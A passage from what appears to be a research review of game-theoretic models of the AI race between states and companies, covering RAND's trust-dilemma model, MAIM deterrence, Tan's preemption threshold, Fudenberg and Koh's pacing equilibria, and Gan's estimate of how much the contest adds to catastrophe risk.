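Each state does best by matching the other's choice to pause or race, so this point lies in the Trust world. To pause, each state has to be about 48% sure that the other will too. For equal states, Trust covers values of C from about 1.6 to 8.9. Below that range both race, and above it both pause whatever the other does. The RAND model has no such upper limit because in it a country can't reduce the shared danger by holding back alone.

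When the leader is ahead by 0.2 and C is 2, the laggard wins only 12% of the time if both states pause. Racing raises its chance of winning to 38% and its payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. If the leader raced too, its own payoff would fall from 0.51 to 0.45, so it stays careful, and the game is in the Subversion world. The total chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. If C were above about 3.6, the laggard would pause as well.

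A smaller prize or more luck makes pausing more attractive. For equal states, mutual pausing becomes stable at C = 1.6 when W is 1, and at C = 0.8 when W is 0.7. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 has about the same effect as this reduction in W.

The assumed 15% risk matters just as much. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those surveys covered the risk from advanced AI in general, not how much risk a race adds. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost in capability, mutual pausing would become stable only above C = 2.9. At a 30% risk, it would be stable above about C = 0.6.

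The "moratorium" in this model is also careful development rather than a halt, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and gets a payoff of 1. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins the race in their model. It would need another term to include the chance that nobody can build superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly take loss of control seriously. They cite open letters from AI researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that followed. But a state's choice depends on the value its decision-makers assign to C. In September 2026, according to CBS News, President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy". A leader who believes this would put C near zero, and at that value two equal states would both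 race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposed deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A rival could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb data centres. The three thought the leading AI powers already faced this threat, because projects aimed at AI dominance are easy to disrupt.

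MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction in name, but it relies on a preventive attack. A government has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a forecast of what the rival's project will achieve, whereas under nuclear deterrence it retaliates after an attack.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival gained dominance. Sabotage would stop the rival's project half the time, but carries a 10% chance of a war in which the state would lose 200. If q is the chance that the project would bring dominance when left alone, sabotage reduces the expected loss from dominance by 50q and adds an expected loss of 20 from war. It is worthwhile only if q is above 40%, and the rival has little reason to fear it when q is lower.

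If the risk of war is only 1%, the threshold falls to 4%. The threat then becomes believable much earlier, but at that threshold 24 of every 25 projects attacked would never have brought dominance. Confidence that sabotage won't escalate therefore strengthens deterrence but also encourages attacks on projects that pose no such danger.

The state also has to estimate q. Katzke and Futerman are right that a large data centre is hard to hide, but a satellite image doesn't show what system researchers are training inside it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. If those abilities improve very quickly near the end, q could rise from a few percent to near certainty between two intelligence reports. A government that wanted to act in time would then have to strike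 while the evidence was still weak.

Escalation is just as hard to predict. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might expect an attack on American data centres to stay limited, whether it used cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. That expectation makes the attack more tempting, but the United States might not share it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building large data centres away from cities. These measures could limit casualties and misunderstandings, but they would not show whether a project was close to success.

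### Making defeat more bearable

Other researchers at RAND have looked for stability without threats of attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military systems that a rival might develop with AI. They were inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it, and it does not require an agreement with China.

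In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, this would raise B, the value of coming second. If B rises from 20 to 60 in the earlier example, the gain from racing falls from 16 to 8. With a shared cost of 10, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, although each country would still need to be 80% sure that its rival won't race. Both countries need this protection, because if only the United States has it, China still gains 16 by racing, so it races.

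Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, since a well-protected AI industry is harder to sabotage. If China could no longer disrupt an American project with a cyberattack, it would have to accept the project or consider a larger attack. Submarines made nuclear rivals safer by protecting each side's ability to retaliate, but protecting an AI project that might destroy that ability could make them less safe. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which would give each country some reason to believe that the other was not using its protection to prepare for dominance.

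### Whether winning would be decisive

The case for racing, Katzke and Futerman's reply and MAIM all start from the belief that the winner could dominate the loser. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that even a clear winner might be unable to dominate the others, and that racing is more dangerous than its supporters claim.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate its rivals. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to find its submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence that let almost nothing through. James Fearon, in a 2025 volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argued that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, a nuclear-armed loser could still deter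 attacks that threatened its survival.

A lead might also take effect slowly, because new designs still have to pass through procurement and production, or disappear quickly, because spies might steal the winner's methods. *The Myth of the AI Race* adds that the United States and China are not on the same path to AI leadership, so there may be no single finish line. Katzke and Futerman themselves think that if AI improves gradually, other countries could keep up.

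These doubts do not necessarily remove the incentive to race. Suppose the stake, A - B, is 400 if winning is decisive and 40 if it is not. Even a 10% chance that winning is decisive nearly doubles the expected stake, from 40 to 76. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, a decisive technology is also much more dangerous. Let the shared cost be 150 if winning is decisive and 5 if it is not, and keep x at 0.3.

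| Chance that winning is decisive | Gain from racing | Shared cost | Game | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 8 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| **10%** | 15 | 20 | Trust dilemma | 78% |
| **50%** | 44 | 78 | Trust dilemma | 57% |
| **100%** | 80 | 150 | Trust dilemma | 53% |

With these numbers, countries that know winning is not decisive are in a prisoner's dilemma, but each loses only 5 from mutual racing. As winning becomes more likely to be decisive, racing becomes far more harmful and mutual restraint becomes stable. This pattern depends on danger rising with decisiveness. If each country lost 5 from mutual racing in every row, all four games would be prisoner's dilemmas, as supporters of racing assume.

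Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a trust dilemma, this is true only if each country is confident enough that the other will hold back. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published by War on the Rocks, points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's AI development. They could still make each side somewhat more confident that the other will hold back.

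## Does a larger shared catastrophe stop a race? 2025 and 2026

In the RAND model, two countries can sustain restraint once the harm they would share exceeds the gain from racing, which fits the common intuition that the threat of a large enough disaster would make everyone cautious. The finance researcher David Tan disputes that intuition in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. He argues that if ruin would fall on both rivals alike, its size does not affect whether they race. In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh published a model with nearly the opposite result, in which firms slow down when the danger is high enough.

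### How the cost of ruin cancels

In Tan's model, two states can each deploy an AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. That state is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 - π it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and both states lose D. The expected payoffs are

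leader: (1 - S)πV - (1 - π)D - I

follower: SπV - (1 - π)D.

The expected cost of ruin, (1 - π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a state compares them. The state prefers to lead when

V > I/((1 - 2S)π).

Tan calls the right-hand side the preemption threshold. He compares it with a survival threshold, above which the leader's own payoff is positive:

V > (I + (1 - π)D)/((1 - S)π).

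Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AGI is 80% likely to be safe, and the winner takes everything, so S is 0.

| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemption threshold** | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| **Survival threshold** | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| **Payoff from leading when V = 20** | -14 | -194 |
| **Payoff from following when V = 20** | -20 | -200 |

At V = 20, leading is better than following by 6 in both columns. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A tenfold increase in D makes this region much wider by greatly raising the value an AGI would need to justify the risk, without making either state more eager to deploy.

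Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not strike first can expect the peace to continue, so waiting is worth about 0 instead of -20. Its threshold for striking is then (I + (1 - π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons. This is the survival threshold with S = 0, so the two cases differ only in what a state expects to happen if it waits. With S = 0, the threshold rises with D.

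Tan compares leading with following at a single moment and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Ordinary preemption can explain why mutual waiting might not last. Suppose D is 100, V is rising, and both states know that one of them will deploy when V passes 37.5. Just below that value, leading is worth almost 0 and following is worth -20, so each state would rather deploy first than let the other do so. Deployment therefore moves earlier, as it did for firms adopting a new technology, until V is 12.5 and leading and following are both worth -20.

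But this unravelling requires a point at which some state would want to deploy even if its rival were going to wait. Suppose D is 1,000, the chance of safety stays at 80%, and nobody expects V ever to exceed 200. Leading is then always worth less than 0, so a state that trusts its rival to wait does best to wait too. The larger catastrophe makes mutual restraint possible, but a state that expects its rival to deploy would still rush to deploy first. This argument is a reconstruction from Tan's payoffs. Tan does not work out when states would choose to deploy, and leaves the value of waiting to later research.

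He says his result is consistent with the RAND model because that model describes states deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race already under way. The shared harm also cancels out in the RAND model when the rival is certain to race.

### Rivals who think they are safer

The cancellation is exact only if a state thinks its rival's AGI would be just as safe as its own. If S is 0, a state that puts its own chance of safety at π₁ and its rival's at π₂ prefers to lead when

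V > (I - (π₁ - π₂)D)/π₁.

With D = 100, a state that gives itself an 80% chance of deploying AGI safely and its rival 70% has a threshold of 0. It would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it to stop its rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous. Tan calls the extra incentive, (π₁ - π₂)D, the saviour premium. This premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so a state that fears a larger disaster may hurry more. If each state believes it is safer than its rival, at least one of them is wrong.

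The formula also implies the opposite effect when a state thinks its rival is more likely to be safe, although Tan does not pursue this. A state that gives itself a 70% chance of safety and its rival 80% has a threshold of about 29, and a larger catastrophe would raise it further.

Tan doubts the common expectation that a limited AI disaster would serve as a warning shot and make developers more careful, because states would mainly learn from it that D is larger, and D cancels out. But they might also learn that their AGI is less likely to be safe. If their estimate of that probability, π, fell from 80% to 40%, the preemption threshold would double from 12.5 to 25, because a leader wins the prize only if its AGI works as intended. Tan's own formula therefore implies that a warning about the probability of disaster has some effect, though much less than it should, since the survival threshold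 would rise from 37.5 to 175.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes, among other remedies, a liability that does not cancel out because only the leader bears it. If the leader must pay K when its AGI proves unsafe, the preemption threshold with S = 0 becomes (I + (1 - π)K)/π. In the example with D = 100, a liability of 100 raises the threshold to 37.5, the original survival threshold. A liability of 200 raises it to 62.5, the threshold that a planner would set by adding both states' payoffs. Tan recommends the larger liability, which is twice D, because a state that deployed only when it expected to gain would still ignore its rival's losses.

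Nobody could collect a liability payment after human extinction, so Tan wants the leader to deposit the money in advance, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The leader would forfeit the deposit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster followed. In his formula, however, the leader pays only if the AGI proves unsafe. The certain loss of a deposit of 40 deters an uncertified deployment as much as a one-in-five chance of paying a liability of 200.

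Even so, no state or company could deposit a sum comparable to the cost of global ruin. Tan concedes this and expects liability to work best against severe disasters that people would survive. A smaller deposit still raises the threshold, but a state that expects total dominance may be willing to lose it.

Prize-sharing makes following less bad. For the states to wait as long as the planner would, the follower's share has to be at least

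S = (1 - π)D/(I + 2(1 - π)D).

This is 40% when D is 100 and 49% when D is 1,000. At 50%, neither state gains anything by leading. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits from advanced AI. But he sets S near zero because he expects the winner to dominate the loser completely, and a winner that strong could also refuse to share, which is the commitment problem from the theory of preventive war.

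Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that Tan's remedies need an authority that can coerce the competitors, and no such authority exists. He proposes a voluntary body that would match AI developers who could benefit from sharing computing power or data, charge them a fee, and spend it on safety research. He also corrects Tan's condition for the suicide region to exist, which wrongly includes V. The correct condition is

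D > IS/((1 - 2S)(1 - π)).

If the winner takes everything, the region exists whenever there is any risk, so safety research can close it completely only if the follower keeps something. With a follower's share of 10%, I = 10 and D = 100, the AGI would have to be 98.75% safe to close the region. The developers' cooperation would also bring AGI closer. Kapelko shows that his scheme fails if too much of the research it pays for ends up improving capabilities.

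### Pacing behind a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026. They ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing what safety researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends their profits. This rate can grow as the more advanced firm gets further above the threshold.

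If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, the first earns profits at a rate of e^(αA₁ - βA₂). Here α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides how far to go before stopping to wait.

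In one of the paper's examples, with every rate divided by ten so that time is in years, α is 20%, β is 10%, r is 30% and g is one half. For level firms at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(r - g(α - β)), or 4.0, times a firm's current yearly profit. If we assume for simplicity that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, racing forever is worth 1/(r - (α - β) + λ) times that profit.

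| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 4.5 | 4.0 | Racing only |
| **9%** | 3.4 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing |
| **15%** | 2.9 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

Setting the two values equal gives the hazard at which pacing becomes possible:

λ ≥ (1 - g)(α - β).

In the example, a firm that slows from full speed to speed g gives up profit growth of (1 - g)α, or 10 percentage points a year. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets half of that back, so pacing is an equilibrium when it avoids a hazard of at least 5% a year. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the avoidable hazard exceeds (1 - g)α, or 10% a year. Above that level, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

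When the hazard grows with the distance above safety, the same two limits apply to the effective hazard. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the growing hazard.

Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In an example with an effective hazard of 9%, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that is slightly ahead and has just reached the threshold. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader can slow down and both will be safe from then on. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader races too, because racing immediately is worth 3.45 to it and slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 3.40.

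A hazard that firms accept may be far too high for everyone else. At 2% a year, the chance of disaster within 20 years is 33%, and firms that discount the future at 30% a year will accept it. They also count only their own lost profits. If a disaster cost each firm a further ten times its yearly profit at the time, the value of racing at a 2% hazard would fall from 4.5 to 3.6, below the value of pacing. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters in this model, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about losses to society.

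Faster safety research also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, firms give up less by pacing, and the limits fall from 5% to 2% and from 10% to 4%.

Pacing has to start early, because AI that is already ahead of safety remains dangerous during a pause. With a constant hazard of 9%, two firms that are level with each other will wait for safety only if it can catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they prefer to race, because they expect too much danger during the wait while their profits stand still. In this example, 15 months of racing from the threshold is enough to make them prefer racing to waiting. At a hazard of 15%, they would wait up to about 27 months.

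Cooperation between firms isn't always safe either. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a firm's own progress is profitable enough, both firms can earn more by taking turns running ahead of the safety threshold than by pacing.

### Hidden progress

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In a further version, a new system stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time and brings profits and danger only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly races during this time keeps its lead even if its rival then races too.

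With the same numbers and a constant hazard, the longest delay at which the firms can sustain pacing is:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| **5.5%** | 0.4 years |
| **6%** | 0.9 years |
| **7%** | 2.0 years |
| **9%** | 6.1 years |
| **10% or more** | Any delay |

When the hazard is below 5%, the firms cannot sustain pacing, however short the delay. Openness about internal systems therefore matters most when the hazard is just above that limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide this openness. Fudenberg and Koh probably understate the danger of secrecy, since a system that a company uses only internally could also cause a disaster.

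### When a firm can stop only once

The same two economists studied a simpler decision in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026). Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. The danger comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it ends when both have stopped. The firms keep the profits from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, and the hazard starts at 10% a year and grows by 40% a year. Both firms stop when the hazard reaches 50%, which takes about four years, or 2.3 years if the hazard starts at 20%. Above that level, even a firm with no active rival would rather stop, so a firm that stops can be confident that the other will follow.

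Slow detection weakens this confidence. In an example where racing leads to disaster after one year on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. At a hazard of 55% a year, this threshold falls to six years, so firms need faster detection when the technology is less dangerous.

Trust also matters, because a rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. In the same example with the higher hazard and an average detection time of two years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm thinks the other is less than 9% likely to be rational. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop immediately or race forever. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. Firms need this little trust because racing in this example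 is nearly suicidal.

Improving monitoring can at first make it harder to stop a race. Two firms might agree to stop on the same day, but if each can quickly detect whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof. Suppose each thinks the other is about 8% likely to be rational. They can stop together if detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, but not if it takes between seven months and 2.3 years. If detection takes less than seven months, a firm can be willing to stop first because a rational rival will soon follow.

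All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. If the danger remains, a firm that stops gives up profit growth and avoids only the further increase in risk. It then stops when α is no more than the yearly increase in the hazard divided by r + λ. Suppose α is 30%, r is 10% and the hazard is rising by 10 percentage points a year. The firm stops at a hazard of 10%, where the threshold for α is 50%, but continues at a hazard of 40%, where the threshold is 20%. Greater danger prolongs the race here because a firm that already expects disaster has little left to protect, which is a different reason from Tan's.

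### Why the results differ

A small example, constructed for this report and not taken from the papers, shows where they differ. Suppose a state gains 10 by racing, but racing carries a 20% risk of a ruin in which it would lose D. Whether it should race depends on the risk that remains if it holds back.

| If the state holds back | Remaining risk | It should hold back if D is above |
|---|---|---|
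| **Its rival deploys the same system at the same time** | 20% | No value is high enough |
| **Its rival deploys after slightly more testing** | 19% | 1,000 |
| **Its rival stops half the time** | 10% | 100 |
| **Its rival always stops** | 0% | 50 |
| **Its rival deploys a more dangerous system** | 25% | No value; a larger D favours racing |

The limit in the last column is the gain from racing divided by the amount by which restraint lowers the risk. Tan assumes that restraint does not lower the risk at all. If restraint lowers it even slightly, a large enough catastrophe will deter the state, although it may have to be enormous.

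The same rule explains the thresholds that Roussel and colleagues found for two equal states when the winner takes everything. If its rival pauses, a state gains 0.195 by racing and raises the risk of catastrophe by 12.3 percentage points, so it should pause if the loss from a catastrophe is above 1.6. If its rival races, the state gains 0.243 by racing too but raises the risk by only 2.7 points, because the rival would probably have won and endangered both of them anyway. It should then pause only if the loss is above 8.9.

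In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the more advanced firm determines the danger, so a leader can lower it by slowing down. If two firms are equally advanced, neither can lower the danger while the other keeps racing, which is the position Tan describes. Pacing works because when one firm slows down, the other does too. Tan's states cannot expect this, since each assumes the other is about to deploy.

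"A larger catastrophe" also means different things in these papers. Tan increases the loss and keeps its probability fixed, while Fudenberg and Koh increase the probability and keep the loss fixed at the firm's future profits.

### Which assumption fits AI

Tan's assumption is most plausible when two developers are almost level and about to deploy, and much less plausible when one has a clear lead, as his own model shows. He assumes that the chance of safety rises with research time τ as 1 - e^(-λτ), where λ is now the speed of learning. If λ is 0.4 per year, the AGI is about 80% safe after four years and 86% safe after five. Suppose the rival is a year behind and will benefit from the extra year of safety research. With V = 20 and I = 10, the leader should then hold back if D is above about 90, even if it loses the race. The plausibility of Tan's assumption therefore depends on how far apart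 the leading developers are and whether a rival would use the safety methods that a cautious leader discovered.

Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would let a leader be patient while its rival was far behind. He expects the danger to return near the end of the race, when a lagging state that sees the leader about to deploy might rush to release an unsafe system of its own. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such final moment, because neither firm can win outright and a firm that falls behind still earns profits. Tan's conclusion would therefore fit better if the race ended with one side gaining a decisive advantage, and theirs would fit better if progress were gradual.

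Their model depends on both firms knowing where the safety threshold is and how fast it moves. Real developers disagree about how dangerous current systems are, so each could sincerely claim to be below the threshold while its rival thought it was far above. Safety research might also slow down during a pause if researchers need to study the most advanced systems.

Tan thinks recent history supports him, because the United States and China sped up their AI programmes in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. But governments that did not believe the warnings would also have sped up. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need evidence of whether a government that took the danger seriously thought its own restraint would change what its rival did.

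## Competing AI companies: how much danger the contest adds, 2025 and 2026

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can slow down together once the danger is high enough. Other economists have asked how the number of competing AI companies affects the danger, and how much of the companies' haste comes from the contest rather than impatience.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which makes them more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. They find that spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

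An example simpler than their model gives the same result. Suppose n equal firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each spends a fraction f of its part on speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe with probability f. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely 0, and a catastrophe -1 to every firm. If each firm chooses its best response, then

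f = (n - 1)/(3n - 1).

| Firms | Fraction spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Payoff for each firm | Payoff for a firm that quits while the rest race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 20% | 0.20 | -0.20 |
| **3** | 25% | 0 | -0.25 |
| **5** | 29% | -0.14 | -0.29 |
| **10** | 31% | -0.24 | -0.31 |

A firm's carelessness matters here only if that firm wins. If one of two equal firms works 10% faster, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. If one of five equal firms does so, its chance rises from 20% to 21.6%, a relative gain of about 8%, with the same loss of safety.

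With more than three firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. They race anyway, because a firm that quits is still exposed to the others' mistakes and can no longer win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. According to an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The three also see merit in a public project that puts safety first, since it could make private firms more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may ask for regulation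 simply because common limits would relieve the pressure on it to keep up.

### Matching the least careful developer

A year earlier, one of the three, Polborn (2025), had reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the paper's model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology, for example how much an AI system may do on its own. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses.

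If there is no catastrophe, the odds of winning follow Hirshleifer's ratio form. Let x measure how loose a developer's restrictions are, and let α measure how decisive a small advantage is. With N developers, developer i wins with probability

xᵢ^α/(x₁^α + ... + x_N^α).

Suppose α is 3 and the risk rises in proportion to x. One developer chooses a level that brings a 5% risk, and its rival chooses a level that would bring only 3%. The stricter developer wins 18% of the time. If it loosens its restrictions to match, it wins half the time and the risk stays at 5%, because the other developer has already created that risk. However much it fears a catastrophe, it gains by matching, as long as it values winning. The same is true of any developer stricter than its least careful rival. All developers therefore choose the same restrictions in every pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one where nobody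 chooses at random.

Loosening restrictions beyond the common level adds danger, and the developer that values victory most is the first to find this worthwhile, so its preferences alone determine how low the common risk can be. On a scale where a catastrophe is -1 and losing safely is 0, two developers that value winning at 0.1 can settle at a risk as low as 6.7%, and two that value it at 0.01 can settle at 0.7%. When one of each kind compete, both face a risk of at least 6.7%. It is also always an equilibrium for every developer to choose the loosest possible restrictions, since none can then reduce the danger alone.

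The next table gives the lowest risk at which developers can settle when the most eager one values winning at 0.1.

| Developers | Risk at α = 3 | Risk at α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 6.7% | 42% |
| **3** | 6.1% | 40% |
| **5** | 4.7% | 38% |
| **10** | 3.4% | 34% |

A decisive contest produces a very high risk even though the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. The risk is highest with two developers, as Polborn found. His formula gives lower figures than the table for large groups, such as 21% for ten developers at α = 30, because it covers only whether a developer would gain by loosening its restrictions slightly, while the table also covers larger changes.

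### Whether fewer companies would be safer

Merging five companies into two would lower the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 20% in the fixed-pool example, but raise it from 4.7% to 6.7% in Polborn's model with α = 3. The results differ because only the winner's carelessness does harm in the fixed-pool example, so carelessness is less risky for a firm that will probably lose. In Polborn's model, a careless developer endangers everyone whether or not it wins, and loosening restrictions is less likely to bring victory when there are more rivals.

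AI companies deploy powerful systems during the contest, which is closer to Polborn's assumption. But they also have to divide scarce computing power between speed and safety, whereas he treats restrictions as free. A single developer would be safest in both models, although neither includes the danger of giving one company so much power.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition may lead firms to deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or to delay deployment to learn from a rival's experiments.

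### Three motives for speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to measure how much of AI companies' haste comes from the contest. The model covers the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its AI more capable, another 5% to safety, and the rest to serving customers.

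Slower progress gives safety research more time. In Gan's example, an extra year of research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. But slower progress also exposes the companies to dangerous systems for longer, so it helps only if the research removes more danger than the longer exposure adds.

In this model, companies have three reasons to hurry. A payoff today is worth more to them than one next month. Each bears only part of the harm its speed may cause, since a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' businesses. And the company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

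Gan expresses these motives as a hurdle, which is the reduction in total hazard needed to justify one more month of delay. The hurdle works as follows with three companies.

1. A month's delay costs a company 0.25% of its expected payoff through impatience.
2. It costs another 2.5% because rivals become more likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%.
3. The company can slow only its own systems, which account for a third of the danger. It accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%.

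Let N be the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The hurdle for a racing company is then

N(r + κπ(N - 1)/N).

Under a common rule that sets the best speed for all three companies, the hurdle is only r. The companies all arrive together, so none loses ground, and the rule includes the whole danger.

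| Motives at work | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three** | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Impatience and the prize** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Impatience and partial responsibility** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Impatience alone (common rule)** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

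A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1% if the companies also spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%.

The contest's share of the danger depends on which motive one removes first. Removing the prize from the full race lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies already bear the whole danger, removing the prize lowers it by only 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%. When companies bear only part of the danger, every private reason for speed, including the prize, has three times the weight, so no single way of dividing the gap between the two motives is correct.

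A shared rule this strict almost stops capability research, but the takeoff still ends after 69 months because the companies' computing power doubles every six months. A government might not tolerate such a delay. The best rule that adds no more than 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

### What the numbers depend on

Gan takes the 75% as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based the figure on judgment. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses the value of a head start that would make them do so. He attributes to the contest whatever impatience and partial responsibility cannot explain. He has therefore calculated how much a head start would have to matter to produce such a race, but has not measured how much it does.

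The results depend a good deal on how much a head start matters. In the baseline, a company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If a head start mattered half as much, racing companies would devote only 8% of their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would devote the maximum of 95%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%.

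Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if the prize is removed before partial responsibility, and 20% if it is removed after. The average is 44%, so partial responsibility is now the larger cause.

The calibration fails below about 11.8%, because impatience and partial responsibility alone would push the companies past 50%, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give lower median estimates, of 5% to 10%. He argues that the probability in his model should be higher because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff. That is reasonable, but the conclusion that the contest causes most of the danger applies only if the danger is large.

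The calibration also fails in three other cases:

- The takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed.
- A 12-month pause at the start would still leave the risk above about 49%, instead of lowering it to 40%.
- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having systems in use rather than from training stronger ones.

If Gan keeps the value of a head start at its baseline level, the companies spend 95% of their computing power on capability research in takeoffs of 9 or 12 months, so the failure for short takeoffs does not mean that they would be careful.

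### Restraint by one company

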